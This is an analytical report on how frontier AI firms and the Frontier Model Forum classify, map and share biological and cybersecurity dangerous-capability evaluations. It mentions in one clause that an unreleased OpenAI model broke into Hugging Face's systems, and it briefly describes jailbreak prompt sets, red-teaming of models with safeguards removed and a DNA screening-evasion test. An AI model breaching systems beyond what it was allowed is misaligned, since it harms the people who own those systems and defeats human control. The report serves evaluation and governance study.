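- discovering a new "zero-day" exploit, a way to use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or helping someone to do so;
- developing complex malware, or helping someone to do so;
- escalating privileges, which means gaining permissions that the attacker should not have, or helping someone to do so;
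- carrying out an autonomous attack on a hardened target, meaning a well-protected one.

The first four bottleneck tasks roughly correspond to the listed skills of reconnaissance, malicious code, vulnerability discovery and network operations. The last draws on several skills. Social engineering and tool usage have no corresponding bottleneck task, so a firm could test them thoroughly and still be unsure what the results meant for a threshold.

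The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The Forum's example of attack planning is collecting public information about threats. In Microsoft's framework, however, a model that can do this but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack belongs at the "Low" level. Comparing the model with other resources is therefore crucial, because a model that only matches a search engine does not remove a bottleneck. The Forum does not specify which resources to use for the comparison.

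The 2026 report advises firms to weigh the results of several evaluations together with other evidence, because no single test is likely to be conclusive. It sets no pass mark and says that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. This approach is sensible while individual tests have such serious flaws, but it also means that two firms could share their results and still reach different decisions.

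In August 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only "High". Being unable to rule out a capability is a lower bar than showing that a model has it, and the Forum does not recommend either standard over the other. Almost four months later, the Zero Energy results separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra in the same way, which lends some support to OpenAI's caution.

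The Forum also leaves open how to count a small amount of help given to many people. A model might make each novice only slightly more dangerous but help so many that defenders could not cope. A controlled trial measures the average improvement per person, so researchers would also need to estimate how many people would misuse the model.

### The members' thresholds

The Forum quotes the cyber thresholds of all six members in a table accurate to January 2026, including only thresholds on which it sees consensus. The summary below separates help that a model gives people from attacks that it automates.

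| Member | Levels quoted | Help for people | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One | A moderately skilled person finds valuable new vulnerabilities and automates their exploitation | No separate level |
| Anthropic | One | The model significantly enhances sophisticated, destructive attacks | The model automates such attacks |
| Google DeepMind | One | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No separate level |
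| Meta | Three | No stated level of help | Compromise of a well-protected corporate network; exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; a further level covers large-scale fraud |
| Microsoft | Four | "High" and "Critical" cover help for less skilled attackers; "Critical" also covers experts attacking hardened targets | Partial automation of minor tasks at "Medium" |
| OpenAI | Two | "High" covers removing bottlenecks to larger operations | "High" includes whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets; "Critical" includes zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help |

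The consensus looks weaker in the members' own wording than in the Forum's summary. Only Microsoft mentions low-skilled attackers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not specify a skill level, while Meta and OpenAI mostly describe what the model can automate. A trial with novices would be directly relevant to Microsoft's thresholds, but Meta would learn more from a cyber range.

The targets also vary in how well they are defended. The target in Meta's framework is a corporate network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor login, whereas OpenAI's "High" level requires only "reasonably hardened" targets. The Forum acknowledges there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. It also observes that the frameworks generally neglect skilled and well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm, though Microsoft's "Critical" level is an exception.

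Even a single company may describe its threshold in more than one way. The wording in the table, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasises automation. In December 2025, OpenAI said that "High" would include a model that could "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. A model that helped a skilled team without automating its work might meet the December description but not the earlier one.

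Some of the table may already be out of date. Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote its policy on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum's report came out, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. In its notes on the changes from February to May, the company mentions its thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but not one for cyber operations, so the notes don't show whether the rewrite changed the cyber wording.

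OpenAI's thresholds are likely to change as well. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, it had identified possible "Critical" capabilities in Astra, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently. In July, the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, but it did not specify any changes to their cyber thresholds.

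### How the scheme differs from the biology one

The most obvious difference from the biology brief is where tests of agents appear. The brief lists tasks for agents as one kind of benchmark, while the 2026 report lists capture-the-flag exercises and ranges as separate methods and also includes tests of agents among its capability benchmarks. This is probably partly because agents improved a great deal in the fourteen months between the two documents. Another reason is that a network attack happens on computers, so testers can let a model attempt all of it in a simulation. Much of the work in a biological attack would happen in a laboratory, so testers have to rely more on written questions, partial tasks and human participants.

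Some cyber tests provide more direct evidence than their biological counterparts. An agent that takes over a realistic network has done much of what the threshold describes, whereas answering virology questions shows only that a model has some of the necessary knowledge.

The Forum also separates general science from hazardous knowledge in biology, but it draws no such line in cybersecurity. The same skill often serves both attackers and defenders, since someone who finds a vulnerability can exploit it or fix it. Biology is dual-use too, but the Forum evidently thought it could separate out a more dangerous part. A higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation may mean more help for attackers, defenders or both, and the Forum expects firms to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage the risk.

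The newer scheme is clearer in one respect, because "uplift study" is now another name for a controlled trial. But safeguard evaluations still span both benchmarks and red-teaming.

The Forum calls for collaboration on standard evaluation frameworks, shared red-teaming methods and common benchmarks, but does not propose who should build them. Dividing that work by the six skills would be impractical because a realistic range tests several of them together and almost every agent test involves using tools. Firms could more easily divide it by whole ranges or sets of puzzles, provided that they also agreed on the tools, number of attempts and safeguards to use when running them.

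## Whether the categories were used to find gaps in testing

Firms need to know which tests are missing before they can divide up the work of creating them, and the Frontier Model Forum meant its biology classification to help them find out. In its December 2024 brief, the Forum said it would next map specific threat models onto the classification, which would "help identify gaps in our current evaluation methodologies". By the end of July 2026, the Forum had listed no such mapping among its publications.

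The Frontier Model Forum may have privately made a map of which attack steps are tested. It publishes material on biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it, because the material could be dangerous or draw attention to dangerous ideas. The Forum would have an obvious reason to withhold a list of attack steps that nobody tests. But it had already published the steps, and a table of such broad categories would probably add little that an attacker could use. Its later biology briefs also don't refer to a private map.

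### What the mapping would look like

The biology brief already contains most of the material for a map of testing coverage. It divides one of its four domains, hazardous knowledge, into six steps and leaves the other three undivided, which makes nine headings. A table of these headings against the three methods would have 27 cells, and someone looking for gaps would mark each cell as covered or empty.

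The table below places five tests in this grid, and each placement involves some judgement. Earlier sections covered all of them except GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Ackerman and colleagues describe as a test of general biological knowledge.

| Heading | Benchmark | Red-teaming | Controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | GPQA | – | – |
| Scientific reasoning | ProtocolQA | – | – |
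| Hazardous knowledge: ideation | – | – | OpenAI's 2024 trial |
| Hazardous knowledge: design | – | – | – |
| Hazardous knowledge: acquisition | – | – | OpenAI's 2024 trial |
| Hazardous knowledge: build | Virology Capabilities Test | – | OpenAI's 2024 trial |
| Hazardous knowledge: release | – | – | OpenAI's 2024 trial |
| Hazardous knowledge: amplify | – | – | – |
| Automated processes | ABLE | – | – |

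These five tests fill eight cells and leave 19 blank. Other tests, such as WMDP, would fill some of the blanks, but WMDP's 1,273 biology questions touch on several steps, so someone would have to sort them one by one.

Some empty cells are not worth filling. For example, a developer would learn almost nothing about an attack from a controlled trial of whether a model helps people recall textbook biology. Which gaps matter also depends on the threat model. For a person with little training who wants to make a known pathogen, the "design" row matters less, because that person doesn't need a new agent. Controlled trials of acquisition, build and release matter a great deal, because the members' thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps people with little training. For a trained biologist who wants to make something new, design and automated processes would matter more.

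Testing can also be incomplete within a filled cell. The Virology Capabilities Test is in the "build" row, but it covers viruses, not bacteria. The grid also doesn't show whether testers ran a model with or without safeguards. Adding that distinction would double the number of cells to 54.

Gaps in testing are most damaging when causing harm requires a chain of steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a biology benchmark for AI agents, recommends tasks that correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Suppose a pathway has five steps and a model succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four that testers have examined. If the steps are independent, the model would complete those four about 41% of the time. Its chance of completing all five could be anywhere from zero to 41%, depending on the untested step.

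### Lists without domains

The appendix to the December brief is the closest thing the Forum has published to an inventory of biological tests. It lists 18 papers, posts and model cards, with the year, author, name and method of each. Twelve entries involve benchmarks, six involve red-teaming and six involve controlled trials, with six entries counted twice because they combine two methods.

Those figures are totals for the three columns of the grid. The appendix does not give each entry's domain, so the twelve benchmark entries might all measure general science or might be spread over all nine rows. Some entries are model cards rather than single tests, and the Forum warns that model cards may mention an evaluation without describing it in depth.

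The Forum labels one entry, Google DeepMind's paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, as both benchmark and red-teaming. Ackerman and colleagues say the paper did not include biological threats. If they are right, a domain column would have exposed the problem, because the Forum would have had to leave it blank for this paper.

The list of tests in the 2026 cybersecurity report has the same limitation, because it labels tests by method but not by skill. Five methods and six skills would make a grid of 30 cells, but the list alone does not give enough information to fill it in. The grid would also have no row for tests of defence, so it could not show whether such tests were missing.

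Outsiders would struggle to sort the evaluations into the categories themselves. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also identifies a gap that the 27 cells don't cover. Developers have mostly evaluated models for standard public release, and have paid less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access.

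### A map for bacteria

An outside team did produce something close to the promised mapping, with the Forum's support. In June 2025, the Forum announced two new benchmarks in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. It had supported both through the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. One was the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. The other was Ackerman and colleagues' bacterial framework, which the Forum described as "aligned with biosecurity threat chains".

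Ackerman and colleagues arrange their prompts under a hierarchy of attackers' tasks, so a tester can trace any prompt to its task and category and combine results at any level. The tester would also immediately see gaps where a task has no prompts.

The second paper in the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), describes how the researchers filled this structure. They gathered more than 7,000 candidate items by red-teaming models, searching existing benchmarks and writing prompts based on web searches. They then cut these to 1,010 by removing duplicates, assessing whether each item could reveal uplift, and checking quality.

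The project shows that a team of ten could connect a threat model to tests in detail, at least for one class of pathogen, but the team used its own categories instead of the Forum's six steps. The result is a benchmark, so it would fill cells in only one column and would not show where red-teaming or controlled trials were missing.

The Forum's June announcement also described a large laboratory trial, which it was funding with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, to test whether a model helps novices carry out a multi-step procedure. The Forum evidently thought the field needed more evidence of this kind. It paid for the trial without publishing a comparison of the available tests, and it did not ask a member firm to run it.

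### What the Forum added in 2025

Three documents from 2025 and two from July 2026 could have completed the mapping or divided up the missing work. None of the five assigns a test or risk area to a named firm, though some would still help someone looking for gaps.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April 2025, describes how developers choose broad risks to examine, work out with domain experts how each might lead to severe harm, and design evaluations around those scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice of method to each developer but suggests a rough order for its three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment comes first, followed by a bottleneck assessment if the first is inconclusive, and then a threat simulation if no bottleneck remains.

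This procedure finds only the bottlenecks that experts have thought of. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails tests of ideation but still helps an attacker in ways that nobody evaluated. It also warns that developers usually assess models one at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details. If the two models came from different companies, each company could cover all 27 cells and still miss the danger. The companies would have to test the models together to find it, and the Forum did not ask anyone to organise such tests.

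*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published in May 2025, was the closest the Forum itself came to the promised map. The paper focused on one threat model, in which an AI model significantly helps non-experts create a biological threat. An appendix matched the warning signs for that threat with suitable methods.

On the grid, the appendix would match red-teaming with ideation, and controlled trials with ideation, acquisition, build and release. It would match benchmarks with automated processes and hazardous knowledge, though it does not separate that knowledge by step. A developer could use this to choose a method but not to find gaps in testing, because the appendix does not show which tests already exist or which cells firms have covered.

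The Forum saw full consensus only on the need to measure how much models help people with low skills, and it left other threat models to possible future work. Several members' thresholds already covered skilled attackers, so a map of testing based on the May brief would miss some of the dangers in the members' own frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* in June 2025. The report classifies risks, not tests, into three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covers at least two of these domains. The Forum expressly left methods for evaluating specific risks out of the report.

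The Forum also described threat modelling as a "distributed effort" by developers, independent researchers and domain experts. It was describing existing practice, in which firms did their own research, commissioned outside studies and drew on what others published. It did not specify who would examine which threat, so two firms could model the same attack and both overlook a different one.

The June report does describe another danger that firms could miss by working separately, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each firm considers only the risk that its own model adds to what is already available, many models could each add an acceptable amount while the total becomes serious. A firm cannot detect this by testing one new model more thoroughly.

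The Forum also said that developers were working on shared tools for the industry, and promised to discuss this work in later technical reports. By July 2026 it had published three more, on safeguards, third-party assessments and cyber risk. Its next biology classification, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), sorts safeguards, so it would not help anyone find missing tests of a model's capabilities.

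### Gaps that the Forum named in 2026

The Forum did identify a large gap in its July 2026 brief on multilingual evaluations. It reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that evaluations for CBRN and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English. Twenty languages are less than 0.3% of the total, but that figure overstates the gap because a small number of languages account for most speakers.

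The December categories could not have revealed this gap, because they don't record the language of a test. A firm could cover all 27 cells without noticing that every test was in English.

Languages would be easier to divide among testers than the biological domains, because the domains "design" and "automated processes" overlap. One team can write tests in Japanese and another in Hindi with little risk of duplicating work. The Forum suggests three tiers of coverage: full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in some others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with few resources. It does not say which languages belong in each tier.

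Joint work has a precedent in an exercise that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models' safeguards across five categories of harm.

The Forum calls such institutes "natural partners" for developing evaluations in native languages. They have public funding, can bring together experts who are native speakers, and can provide secure facilities for sensitive tests. These are good reasons to involve them, but the Forum did not propose an institute for any language, set a deadline or offer a budget, and the brief does not mention any institute agreeing to take part.

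The brief also did not relieve the firms of the work, because it describes building these evaluations as a priority for both developers and governments. A developer that read it and cancelled its own Hindi tests would have no reason to believe that somebody else was writing them. Since the Forum invited both groups to do the work, each could reasonably wait for the other to start.

Some obstacles would remain even if an institute volunteered. Each set of tests needs people who are fluent in the language and expert in the risk. Such people are scarce, which is a strong reason to write each test only once. But export controls may restrict who can see the questions, so an institute in one country might be unable to share its finished test with a firm in another.

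In its 31 July 2026 brief on the risks of combining AI agents with biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum says that "some" developers "may be well-positioned" to evaluate these risks, but does not say which ones or why. It lists better evaluation methods among four areas for future work, but does not propose who should develop them. The footnotes cite the Forum's 2025 briefs on thresholds and safeguards, but not the December 2024 classification.

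Others had already begun work on this gap. RAND had examined whether agents could enable people with limited expertise to use biological tools, and SecureBio had built ABLE. In a footnote, the Forum cites a July 2026 document by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs as evidence that developers consider evaluation methods for agents a near-term priority. This is the closest that any of the five documents comes to connecting a gap with a member firm. But Google DeepMind set that priority for itself, and the Forum does not say whether the other five members should wait for its methods, help to develop them or build their own.

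## Which biological tests the member firms run

If the Forum's members had divided biological testing without publishing a plan, their system cards should show less overlap than before December 2024 and some reliance on one another's results. Anthropic and OpenAI are useful to compare in late 2026 because both list their biological tests by name. If they run the same tests, that would be evidence against a full division of the work, though it would not show what Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft test.

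### Members' tests up to December 2024

Nine of the 18 entries in the biology brief's appendix come from member firms. The table below counts the methods that the Frontier Model Forum listed for those nine. Four entries combine two methods, so the method columns add up to 13.

| Member | Entries | Benchmarks | Red-teaming | Controlled trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
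| Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Forum described the list as non-exhaustive, so the zeros for Amazon and Microsoft don't show that they ran no tests.

Members account for five of the six entries with controlled trials, while outsiders account for seven of the twelve with benchmarks. This split probably arose without any agreement. A company can give trial participants a version of its model that answers dangerous questions, as OpenAI did for its experts. Outsiders need the company's permission to do that, but they can write benchmark questions without it.

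Some members clearly duplicated each other's work. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each had at least one 2024 entry with a controlled trial. Meta's two entries are a research paper and a model card for closely related Llama models, so they may describe the same trial.

The appendix counts documents rather than tests, so it is a poor baseline for measuring change. Better ways to look for a division of work are to follow one firm's list over time and to compare two firms at about the same date.

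### How Anthropic's list changed

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, red-teaming sessions with experts, and long virology tasks. Anthropic also used virology questions with images, questions about biological weapons, and a test of whether a model could evade the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. The remaining tests were FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, a creative biology test, and some short computational tasks.

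Anthropic's list had changed by September 2026, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic still used red-teaming, the long virology tasks, the virology questions with images and the DNA test. The weapons questions, LAB-Bench, creative biology and short computational tasks no longer appeared in the card's section on biological risk. Anthropic had added two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and a planning exercise for teams of scientists.

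Anthropic has a simpler reason to move on than a division of work with OpenAI, and its biology section does not refer to OpenAI's results. A division of work could still produce this pattern, because OpenAI still runs a version of ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench, and Anthropic might have left that subject to OpenAI.

Anthropic sorts its chemical and biological tests by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Easy knowledge tests can't help Anthropic decide whether a model has reached CB-2. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, and says it may spend less time on a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

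Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA test. The company increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work biologically, since the automatic grader can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would fail. It has not said that another firm will take over the subject.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests side by side

The table below lists Anthropic's September tests alongside tests that OpenAI used in October and November. Most of the OpenAI tests come from the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research. The table includes only a selection of tests, so a dash does not mean that a firm never runs that kind of test. The titles of several OpenAI tests do not show who built them. The last column is a judgement about where each test fits in the Forum's 2024 scheme.

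| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Forum method and domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting | Benchmark; hazardous knowledge ("build") |
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | AAV capsid packaging prediction, by Dyno | AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | Benchmark; automated processes |
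| Evading checks on DNA orders | DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, by SecureBio | Screening-evasion benchmark, built and run by SecureBio | Benchmark; hazardous knowledge ("acquisition") |
| Long virology tasks | Two tasks, by Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | – | Benchmark; hazardous knowledge (several steps) |
| Designing RNA sequences | Black-box RNA task, by Dyno | – | Benchmark; automated processes |
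| Laboratory protocols | – | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, by FutureHouse and adapted by OpenAI; TroubleshootingBench | Benchmark; scientific reasoning |
| Knowledge relevant to biological risk | – | Biorisk knowledge | Benchmark; hazardous knowledge |
| Behaviour of proteins and viruses | – | SHP2 Protein Function Prediction; Coronavirus-ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen; Phage-plasmid Co-evolution | Benchmark; scientific reasoning or automated processes |
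| Forecasting experimental results | – | Bio-Probe, by OpenAI | Benchmark; scientific reasoning |
| Inventing computational methods | – | EUREKA-Bench, by OpenAI | Benchmark; scientific reasoning |
| Simulated laboratory work | – | Lab automation evaluation, by Sequitur Research | Benchmark; automated processes |
| Developing harmful scenarios | Red-teaming by experts and non-experts | – | Red-teaming; hazardous knowledge (several steps) |
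| Defending crops against a disease | Planning exercise, with Frontier Design Group | – | No clear method; scientific reasoning |

The first three rows have a test on both sides. The shared name in the second row is the most striking because the subject is so specialised. AAV is a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. In Dyno's test, a model receives 1,000 unpublished sequences for altered versions of the virus's shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble correctly. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above one that fails, so guessing would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

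If OpenAI used Dyno's sequences, both firms used a test that Dyno built, and each ran it on its own model. If OpenAI made its own version, the firms duplicated the work of building the test as well as running it. Either way, the overlap arose after the Forum's brief, since neither the 2024 appendix nor Anthropic's 2025 list includes a test by that name.

The two virology tests have the same subject and may share questions, but their titles alone don't show whether they do. SecureBio's part in the third row is clearer. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio gave a screening-evasion benchmark to several versions of OpenAI's model, some with safeguards and some without.

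Anthropic and SecureBio emphasised different results from this kind of test, one about capability and the other about safeguards, so their findings are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured how well its model could do the task, and found that it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. SecureBio's main finding concerned refusals. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused the task. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time, as the versions with full production safeguards had done throughout.

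Several of OpenAI's other tests are private. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three tests that were new to him. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the chance that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents a method for a prediction task, and OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. The third test, from Sequitur Research, covers simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

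No test in the table is specifically about the "release" or "amplify" steps. Anthropic's red-teaming covered the whole process of developing a weapon, and OpenAI's test of biorisk knowledge may include questions about release, but neither gives a separate score for either step. The table also has no row for general biological knowledge, but this gap is less worrying because strong models can probably answer most textbook questions.

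### How the firms sort their tests

Both firms arrange their biological tests by their own thresholds instead of the Forum's four domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests of "High" biological capabilities, tests of "Critical" ones, and additional assessments that provide information. Anthropic likewise groups its tests by threshold, as CB-1 and CB-2. This arrangement helps a company decide which safeguards to apply, but outsiders who want to know which steps of an attack the tests cover must sort the tests themselves.

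Anthropic's names for its methods are easier to match to the Forum's. Its "automated evaluations" are mostly what the Forum calls benchmarks, and it also uses the terms "red teaming" and "uplift trials". This overlap is weak evidence of the Forum's influence, because these terms were in use before the brief. Anthropic doesn't mention the Forum in its biology section.

Anthropic's red-teamers rated "uplift" from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave the model a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. These ratings are expert opinions, not uplift in the Forum's sense, because nobody attempted the same task without the model. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but its results do not include scores for a control group.

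The planning exercise is even harder to classify. Frontier Design Group, whose staff also worked on the bacterial framework of Ackerman and colleagues, paired five biologists with experts in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease.

The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Because all the teams had the model, the exercise compares specialist and general teams but does not directly measure how much the model added.

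Firms can also report tests of the same subject as measures of risk or as selling points. Anthropic reports tests of protein design, bioinformatics and laboratory protocols in its section on general capabilities. OpenAI likewise separates "beneficial" tests of the Rosalind model from tests for its safety framework. Someone who counted only the risk sections would wrongly conclude that Anthropic barely tests scientific reasoning in biology.

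Refusal tests often appear in another section. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed sets of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which other models wrote to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra's defences, so a good result could not come only from training against the same attacker. OpenAI ran the prompts without the extra filters that protect the finished product. In the Forum's terms, this is both a benchmark and a safeguard evaluation, but it tests only one layer of the safeguards.

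### Which results decide

Firms gain most from sharing tests whose results affect decisions. Anthropic's automated tests now seem to matter less than its work with human experts.

In the black-box RNA task, a model uses a set of scored sequences to predict the scores of others and design new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of them on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person. Using reasoning alone, it also outperformed a standard protein model on the AAV task. In each case it passed a threshold Anthropic had set for notable capability.

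Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, relying heavily on what red-teamers and other participants had observed. They found that the model rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until challenged, and made errors that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR independently reviewed this decision and pointed out that it depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

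Anthropic had good reason not to treat the automated scores as decisive. Both Dyno tests are narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, while developing a weapon would involve long stretches of work without one. Anthropic describes the tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient.

Tests that rely on human judgement also have problems. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as highly as its predecessor, while a third gave it zero. Most of the red-teaming used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed, and Anthropic suspects that this version had poorer judgement than the finished one. Developers remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do, but here that may have made the model look slightly less capable than it is.

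The exercise for the next model was larger and used different scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

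Other firms would struggle to rely on a judgement like this. OpenAI could run Dyno's RNA task on its own model and compare the scores. If Dyno agreed, OpenAI could also use the results of Dyno's 57 participants instead of recruiting its own. But the opinions of Anthropic's red-teamers concern Anthropic's model, and the red-teamers would have to start again to assess OpenAI's.

### What missing details hide

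STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, shows how much a reader needs to know before comparing two benchmark results. Its checklist has 28 questions. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a single test would face 22 or 23. They fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance covers what danger the test relates to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. It also asks for a sample question and answer.
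- Test construction covers the number and type of questions, how the developer checked their quality, and how reliable the grading was.
- Elicitation covers the exact version of the model, its active safeguards and the techniques used to draw out its ability.
- Model performance covers typical scores, the uncertainty in them, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance covers who the human participants were and how they did. If there were none, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison.
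- Interpretation covers the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it and any notable disagreements. Developers should also predict near-term performance and disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release.

An outsider can use the checklist to score a company's report, as McCaslin and colleagues show with a stylised example. The score would measure the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a company could earn full marks for a thorough account of a weak benchmark. If an answer could be dangerous to publish, the standard advises the company to give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and to publish a statement from that body.

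Even within Anthropic's September card, the level of detail varies. For the AAV test, the company gives the number of sequences, the scoring method, the computing resources and the number of attempts. It also reports results under five conditions and names the protein model it used for comparison. For the Virology Capabilities Test, it gives the score, a confidence interval and the experts' average, but not the number of questions or how the experts were recruited. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for a fuller description. It also says that several scores in this group of tests come from an earlier version of the model, without specifying which.

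These omissions matter because small changes to a test can alter the results. When Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the changes as meaningful, and it is probably right. But if an update at one company can shift scores by 0.03 or 0.04, readers can conclude very little from a similar gap between two companies' models.

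Chance adds further uncertainty. If a model answered 58% of the published test's 322 questions correctly in a single run, and the questions were a random sample of virology problems, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

The comparison with human experts is more robust. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, more than two and a half times the experts' average of 0.221, and no plausible difference in software would explain a gap that large.

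Missing details also make it hard to tell whether the firms divide the work among themselves. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often report results from private tests with little documentation. Tests with different names may contain the same questions, and tests with the same name may differ substantially, as OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA does from the original. Counting tests by name could therefore miss some duplication and overstate it elsewhere.

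### Why the tests are alike

Much of the overlap comes from shared suppliers. SecureBio helped build all of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1, and it tested OpenAI's model before release. Only a few organisations have the expertise to write such tests, so firms that seek outside help are likely to find the same ones.

Sharing a supplier means the firms don't have to build every test themselves, but it doesn't make their results interchangeable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that developers give outside testers different levels of access and often define the scope of the testing themselves. SecureBio could therefore use the same questions at two companies and still learn more about one model than the other.

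The two companies' tests may also be similar because their thresholds are. Both companies want to know whether a model could help people with little training make a known weapon, so both test practical virology. This explains the broad subjects better than the details. Concern about novices would not lead two firms independently to test the packaging of AAV shells. It is more likely that they share a supplier or that one copied the test from the other's published card. Legal duties to assess models could also push firms towards similar tests.

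An agreement to divide the work fits the evidence less well. It would explain why OpenAI has tests that Anthropic lacks, but so would the firms' different research interests. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations in-house. It generally takes its figures for rivals' models from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards, and it does not substitute any of these figures for a biological test of its own.

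The private tests would also be awkward to share. Bio-Probe works only while its 21 results remain unpublished, because a model trained on them could reproduce them instead of predicting them. OpenAI could run the test on a rival's model without sharing the results, but it would need access to that model, and the rival would have to trust OpenAI with its prompts and scores.

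## Which cybersecurity tests the member firms run

Firms have many more published tests to choose from in cybersecurity than in biology. The appendix to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report lists 44 documents, counting the CyberGym benchmark paper twice, compared with 18 in the biology brief. The report also has a table showing which members cite each of nine public benchmarks in their system cards and technical reports. This table is the natural starting point for an outsider looking for a division of cybersecurity testing among the firms.

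### Nine benchmarks

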